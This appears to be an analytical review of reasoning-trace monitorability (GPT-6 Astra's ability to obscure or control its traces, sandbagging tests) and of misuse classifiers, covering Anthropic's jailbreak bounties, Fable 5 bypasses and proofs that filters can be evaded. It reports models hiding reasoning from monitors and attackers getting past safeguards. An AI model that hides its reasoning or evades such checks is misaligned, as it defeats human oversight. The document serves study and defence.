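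The other is inheritance from earlier models, since OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes a new model on their outputs. If an earlier model had learned to leave something out of its traces, the new model might copy the omission even if no grader saw its own traces. Redwood raised the same concern about Anthropic, where a model affected by the 8% error might supply training examples for its successors. Developers are known to reuse outputs this way, but it is unclear how much this has reduced monitorability.

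*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes another route, which is now part of OpenAI's ordinary training. The first reasoning models mostly thought and then answered. Newer ones use tools and communicate with people and other AI systems while they work, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions. An agent repairing a program, for example, might reason privately, report its progress, reason again and then ask another agent for help. Graders score the report and the request, but the private reasoning between them is supposed to stay free of training pressure. Mixing graded and ungraded text this closely makes it harder to train one without affecting the other.

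A small experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom, members of UK AISI's model transparency team, suggests that training may produce traces that don't match a model's behaviour even when no grader reads them. They compared two training runs in which a model learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks after being told not to. One run used a KL penalty, a common technique that penalises a model for moving too far from the text its earlier version would have written. The traces from that run did not match the model's behaviour, while those from the other run did. If the penalty covered the trace as well as the answer, it may have discouraged the model from writing openly about cheating, but a difference between two runs is weak evidence for this.

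Accidental grading could also happen in other ways, though these records do not show that any of them has damaged a trace. Human raters might see traces when they judge answers. The same would happen if a company showed traces to users and trained on the users' ratings.

Developers might also choose between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) according to what monitors find. A single choice applies little pressure, since picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information about the monitor (log₂ 16 = 4). But the pressure could build up if developers repeat the choice over many versions and train new models from the ones they pick.

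Retraining a model until a monitor stops raising flags would apply more pressure. OpenAI says monitoring GPT-6 Astra creates opportunities to improve alignment. That could mean this kind of retraining or fixing faulty training environments, which is safer.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

The monitorability score in OpenAI's disclosure comes from a set of 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025. Redwood had no major objection to the method.

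Some of the tests change the model's prompt or environment, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect from the trace that this changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. A third kind checks whether the monitor can predict a property of the result that researchers can verify separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

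For a simple yes-or-no property, the score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that detects 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears an honest attempt.

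In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the actions and answers. Monitors did especially badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's sycophancy shows up in its reasoning. Models that wrote longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

This last finding gives developers a way to increase monitorability. OpenAI trained a series of models with pretraining compute spanning two orders of magnitude and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The "monitorability tax" would then be the extra computing power and a small loss of ability. OpenAI trained each model only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

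### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

OpenAI gave several reasons why reinforcement learning might harm traces even if no grader read them. Length limits reward a model for reasoning less. A model might also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-scoring answers, an effect called conditional spillover. Random noise in training could also make traces drift.

OpenAI measured monitorability at successive stages of two frontier training runs. The score rose in the early stages and changed little after that. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning at frontier scale need not make reasoning traces less informative. However, the measurements reflect the combined effect of all the rewards in those runs, so they do not isolate the effect of a refusal grader. OpenAI also warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

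In one test, on sandbagging (when a model deliberately performs badly), the score did appear to fall late in a frontier training run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later traced the fall to a statistical problem. For each question, the researchers compare 30 attempts made with an intervention (a change to the prompt or environment) and 30 made without it. They originally kept every question on which the measured behaviour was more common with the intervention. But even when an intervention has no effect, random variation makes the behaviour look more common on about half the questions. The monitor then loses points on those questions for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

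The revised method splits the attempts on each question into two groups. A question counts only if the difference between the conditions exceeds 1.96 standard errors in the first group, which has 18 attempts from each condition. The score comes from the other 12 attempts from each condition. Using the same attempts for both purposes would select questions with unusually large random differences and then count those differences as real effects.

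With this correction, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified after about step 600 of training, and OpenAI no longer considered the score reliable enough to report. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, so a monitor had little to detect. The apparent fall in the score was therefore not evidence of concealment, but the test could also no longer show that the traces were still informative. This problem will become more common as models behave better in tests.

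### Controllability before Astra

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published early in 2026, provides further reassuring evidence. It describes a test of whether models can change their traces when told to. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain relevant words or to write only in lower case. If a model cannot follow such instructions, it probably cannot disguise its reasoning for its own purposes.

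The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. The frontier models complied with the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted in their traces that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace raised compliance only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

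The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of traces at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's traces were accidentally exposed to a grader during training, but the low rate suggests that this did not teach the model general control over its traces. A model could still learn to stop mentioning one subject without gaining that control.

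OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low.

### The reversal with GPT-6 Astra

Compliance with instructions about the reasoning trace has since risen. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told the models to answer a history question without reasoning about it in the trace. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol both discussed the question in their traces. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

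Astra also depends less on its reasoning trace. UK AISI tested how well it could solve competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on 37 sets of tasks, including puzzles, programming and science questions.

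| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: compliance with instructions about traces of 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI: compliance with instructions about the trace | – | 48% | 93% |
| UK AISI: time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Separate test: time horizon on mixed tasks without written reasoning | 3.0 minutes | – | Probably 15–40 minutes |

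Both time horizons for Astra are uncertain. UK AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the result. In the separate test, Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, which left too few difficult tasks to measure its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour. Even 19 minutes exceeds the seven minutes that the same group had previously predicted models might pass by 2028.

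When the researchers also added meaningless counting to the prompts, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by as much as 12 percentage points. The extra text contained no reasoning, but it gave the model more positions at which to compute before answering. A trace could therefore help Astra solve a problem without showing a reader how the model solved it.

OpenAI's monitorability score was lower for Astra than for Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Some traces were empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion had influenced the model's answer to a health question. In the second, the opinion affected Astra's answers, but the reasons in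 its traces looked independent of that opinion.

In adversarial tests, Astra could evade monitoring more often than Sol, but it could not hide reasoning that a task required it to write down.

UK AISI found Astra's raw traces generally understandable but more compressed than those of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. It also had trouble getting summaries of the traces, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. An outside evaluator who depends on summaries would have little reasoning to monitor in such a task, even if the raw trace was informative.

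### Explanations for Astra's decline

A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) had listed four threats to monitoring: direct pressure on the trace, indirect effects of training, drift away from readable English, and more reasoning inside the network. Several of these may have affected Astra at once.

Greater ability probably accounts for much of the decline. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything can leave more out of its trace. This fits both the shorter traces and the improvement in monitorability when Astra wrote more. Pachocki gives this as one reason for the decline, along with models' growing ability to reason about and manipulate their own reasoning.

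Ability alone does not explain why controllability rose so sharply. In the earlier study, larger models had only slightly more control over their traces, and reinforcement learning reduced that control. Tomek Korbak, one of that study's researchers, wrote after Astra's release that its controllability had increased during reinforcement learning. He also reported that, across several generations of models, controllability correlated strongly with the ability to work without written reasoning. The correlation supports the capability explanation, but the increase during training suggests that the training had also changed.

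Another possible cause is recurrent depth. Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, which could have reduced its need for written reasoning. Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that OpenAI has used recurrence sparingly. But he did not compare Astra with Sol, and a modest increase in depth could have a large effect on some tasks. Recurrence in Astra also cannot explain why Sol's controllability was already about ten times that of GPT-5.5 Thinking.

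OpenAI may also have put pressure on the traces without noticing. Its detection system should make a repeat of the accident it disclosed in May less likely, and Pachocki writes that the company has tried to follow its rule against supervising the reasoning. But a search for graders that can read traces would not find spillover, or omissions inherited from an earlier model. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra included changes to the grading during reinforcement learning, so the rewards on answers and actions differed from Sol's.

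The supervised communication that Pachocki describes would help explain why controllability rose during training. A model rewarded for controlling what it tells users and other agents might also learn to control nearby reasoning. Hiding the private reasoning from the grader would not prevent this spillover. The explanation is plausible, but Pachocki gives no measurement that separates its effect from the others.

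Stronger refusal training could also have contributed. OpenAI gave Astra new training against jailbreaks, and it refuses far more of them than Sol does. If that training also taught Astra to avoid incriminating subjects in its reasoning, monitorability would fall. No published comparison isolates this effect. OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading between the two models, so the difference in their scores cannot show how much any one change contributed.

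One result from the health test counts against a simple version of this explanation. Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. If habits from Astra's answers had carried over, its traces should have acknowledged the opinion more often too. However, the test concerned deference to a patient, and refusal training might affect reasoning about weapons or break-ins differently.

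## Tests and deployment records of misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier puts no training pressure on the reasoning trace if its verdicts are never used as reward. But a developer can rely on it instead of training the model to refuse more only if it stops determined attackers and lets nearly everyone else through. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tested two generations of classifiers against paid attackers and now uses them to guard its most capable public models.

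### The first generation

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field. A novice building a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so an occasional leaked answer helps much less than reliable access.

Anthropic ran a bug bounty to look for universal jailbreaks, offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a report. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

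None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Some of the highest-scoring answers were long and technical but not especially dangerous, and earned points because of weaknesses in the grading, so these counts may overstate what participants obtained.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's results to make an illustrative estimate of how much the classifiers would hinder a long project. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the protection, because an attack that works on one question will often work on the next.

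The system in the bounty was a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, that it could realistically deploy. It ran automated tests of these classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% by itself and 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model with them took 23.7% more compute.

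The system with the low refusal rate was therefore different from the one that people attacked for thousands of hours. The 2025 results did not show that one system could both withstand paid attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users.

The researchers also compared classifiers with refusal training by measuring how often each version of the system gave harmful answers to a sample of prompts from the bounty. A model with no safety training did so about 16% of the time, and a model trained to refuse did so about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for almost all of the reduction in this test, which favours placing safeguards outside the model. But participants had often reworded their questions to look harmless, which is why even the model with no safety training gave so few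 harmful answers. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also predates Anthropic's reasoning models, and training a model to reason about policy might have reduced the rate more than refusal training did.

At first no one found a universal jailbreak, but a bug bounty against the first-generation classifiers later produced one, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a subsequent summary of the research.

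### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in similar bounties, with eight questions instead of ten. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Added compute (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
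|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Four attacks on the separate input and output classifiers had done this, after an average of 27 hours each.

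The system with the probe has the lowest vulnerability rate, but testers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to establish that it is the strongest. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the system with two classifiers in sequence, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. Even if it had the same rate as the separate input and output classifiers, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the bounties, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

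A bounty also shows only what its participants can do. No participant in this bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

The savings are better established. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The system refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the later tests. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the researchers counted every refused query, and some may have been real attacks.

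Attackers who get past a classifier can also get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers expected that someone would find another attack that reduced accuracy less.

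### Rare misuse and common false alarms

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles one million sessions, of which ten are harmful. If its classifier detects 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
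| Flagged | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | About 990,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flagged session in a thousand is harmful, so the company can't reasonably ban every user it flags. Detecting every harmful session would add half a correct flag on average and hardly change that share. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms, and about one flag in 54 would then be correct.

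A fallback reduces the harm from each false alarm. Suppose a harmless user loses 1 unit of value when refused an answer, and 0.2 units when a weaker model answers instead. The 10,000 false alarms then cause a total loss of 2,000 units instead of 10,000. The company could also catch more misuse by lowering its threshold until it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sessions. Harmless users would then lose as much in total as if the company refused 1% of their sessions. The disadvantage is that a malicious user whom the classifier catches also gets an answer from the weaker model, unless that model refuses or has its own classifiers.

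The 95% applies to each session, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since most attackers repeat the same mistakes and a few learn from them. Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, so it helps a developer a lot to look across sessions.

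### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

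The company had made the classifiers strict so that it could release the model sooner. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered this fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back for roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests. This is somewhat higher than Anthropic's figure of under 5% but doesn't contradict it, because benchmark tasks are not a sample of what people ask.

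The effect of a false alarm depended on how a customer reached the model. Anthropic's own apps fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically. Software that called the model directly received a refusal unless its developer had turned the fallback on. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) advised developers to do this for every request. Anthropic did not charge for reading a request that the classifier blocked before the model had written anything. If Opus 4.8 took over, Anthropic charged 10% of the normal price for rereading the conversation, compared with the usual 125% or more after a change of model.

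After a fallback, Opus 4.8 also handled the later turns in the conversation. A false alarm early in a long programming task could therefore leave a weaker model to do all the remaining work, and a count of flagged sessions does not measure how much work was affected. If several agents were working together, only the flagged one changed models.

Anthropic also began requiring customers, including businesses, to let it keep all their traffic with these models for 30 days. It said it would use the data to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms, but not to train new Claude models. This helps catch attackers who keep trying, but it somewhat reduces everyone else's privacy.

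### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the classifiers sometimes flagged a task only when it was well under way.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again when the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

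The 57% also matters for the fallback, because malicious users caught by Fable 5's classifiers are passed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepts this because Opus 4.8 is much less capable. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The fallback is meant to keep attackers from getting more help from Fable 5 than they could get from Opus 4.8.

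The system card also includes results from outside testers. Anthropic arranged the tests and published the results itself, though UK AISI wrote its own account of its findings.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks; none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
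| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack and about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; none universal |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |

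In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Nearly all of those attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants also couldn't run automated attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked, though a real attacker could do both.

UK AISI worked with fewer restrictions and got further in less time. At launch, its testing was still under way and it could not yet reliably obtain complete, long attacks. It warned that the results were interim and came from a shortened testing period, and that readers should not use the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and said it would respond quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

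This is consistent with the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which concluded that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. That is only a small obstacle for an organised group, though it is a serious one for a casual user.

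Another, unnamed Anthropic partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI succeeded on single questions within hours because it developed a new attack. A developer can train its classifiers on public attacks, so a test that uses only those will tend to overstate how robust the system is.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The improvement is large, but 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks, and a count doesn't show how harmful the resulting answers were.

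*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) is a broader independent test that ran automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three models checked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's responses, while disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked. Because the requests cover many kinds of harm, the results reflect refusal training as well as the classifiers.

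### The undisclosed safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a classifier to detect people using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. At first, when the system flagged one of these requests, it made the model less effective without telling the user, instead of announcing a fallback. Anthropic had described this policy in the system card.

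Many users objected. By June 11 Anthropic had apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. The argument has some merit, but it leaves out how much worse a hidden false alarm is than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, try another model or complain, but a researcher who doesn't know that the model has been weakened may trust a poor result. Outsiders would also have no way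 to check that the false alarms were as rare as Anthropic said.

### Suspension and redeployment

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

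Anthropic argues that this was a minor jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it had given Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets requests within that margin past the classifiers but does not produce the harmful behaviour they are meant to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one kind of harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of it.

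To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own failure, but most of those models are public, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result holds, the classifiers failed to enforce their boundary, but the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

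Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

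The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had dealt with the bypass in under three weeks by training a separate classifier.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how much skill and effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion.

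### Changes to the false-alarm rate

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then, flagged requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic expected the update to help mainly with everyday health questions, biology education and clinical work. Professional biologists gained much less because Fable 5 still would not answer requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

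If the new classifier still catches everything that Anthropic wants to block, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that the company now regards as acceptable. That is a serious drawback, but Anthropic had chosen to accept it and had said so at launch. It believed the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

The size of the reduction doesn't show whether the classifier became better at telling requests apart or just more lenient. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure.

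The safety margin remains wider for the most capable models. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, a wider margin because of its greater cyber ability. The company says Fable 5.1 causes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Opus 5 also has a probe followed by a classifier for cybersecurity, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

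### Missed harm

Anthropic has published several figures for false alarms and fallbacks, but it does not appear to have published how much real misuse Fable 5's classifiers miss. The nearest figure comes from ExploitBench, where three of 410 attempts (0.7%) went unflagged. That test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, which real attackers will make.

Missed misuse is hard to measure because it is rare. In the invented example, the classifier misses one harmful session in every two million, so reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Because data is retained for 30 days, they could instead read sessions that scored just below the threshold. This would improve their chances, but a well-disguised attack might score far lower. Staged attacks avoid the problem of rarity because testers supply the misuse themselves,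 but they show only how the classifier handles attacks the testers thought to try.

### Comparison with trained refusals

GPT-6 Astra relies on both new training against jailbreaks and external classifiers. OpenAI reports rounds of attacks by its own staff, outsiders and automated systems, and it retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they stay fixed. It also says Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's safety overview gives no false-alarm or missed-harm rate for the classifiers, so readers can't compare them with Anthropic's.

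Anthropic still uses refusal training alongside classifiers. It tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on single harmful requests in 16 areas of its usage policy. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time without the deployment safeguards, and Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time with its classifiers active. The difference is within the margin of error. The new classifiers cover a few subjects where the possible damage is greatest, and preventing most ordinary misuse still depends on the model's training.

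The same tests include another safeguard that changes no weights, the instructions that Claude.ai gives the model before each conversation. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without these instructions and 96% with them, although the samples were small. The instructions don't protect people who reach the model through other companies' software, unless those companies write similar ones. Anthropic intends to train future models to address such weaknesses, which would move more of its policy back into the weights.

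In some tests of Mythos 5, including a few on child safety, the reasoning summary contained sensitive details that the model had correctly left out of its final answer. Anthropic said it would explore further ways to limit this after the launch.

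## Limits of filters that see only requests and answers

A misuse classifier could judge every text correctly and still let harm through. The harm may depend on what a user intends to do with an ordinary answer, on several answers taken together, or on an action that an agent takes before it writes any answer. A classifier also can't help if the person running the model has left it out. Other safeguards can reduce these problems.

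### Judging text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether any filter could reliably separate permitted from forbidden text by its meaning. Part of their answer comes from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can determine whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all possible programs into malware and harmless software. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and still stops a great deal of malware.

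Their second result covers text of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user gives it.
- The user may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rule the user has, if any.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can reverse the disguise.

Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the answer must either permit everything or forbid everything. Suppose it permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible rule turns B into A, and the user may know that rule, so A may be an encoded version of B. The third assumption then requires the filter to forbid A as well. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

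The proof treats a possible disguise as a real one. An answer about baking bread could be a coded recipe for a poison, but it almost never is, and a classifier that estimates probabilities can account for this. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result would not apply to a filter that reads the request along with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They did not consider methods that read a model's internal representations, such as probes.

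### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any filter that runs significantly faster than the model, there could be a model, and a way of writing prompts for it, such that the filter can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

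The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long time to solve. One kind asks for the remainder when a very large power of r is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and using more computers does not help. The maker knows the primes and can first replace 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver has to square ten times. The maker works out that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

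In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks statistically like any innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, the result holds for essentially any practical filter, even one with as much time as the model. Misuse filters therefore depend on the model not secretly cooperating with the attacker, and a scheming model could undermine them.

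Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Here they assume that it is very hard to work out whether an answer is harmful, since filtering would otherwise be easy, as they note.

These theorems show that such models can exist, not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one. The model in the main proof looks for puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took over $60 million.

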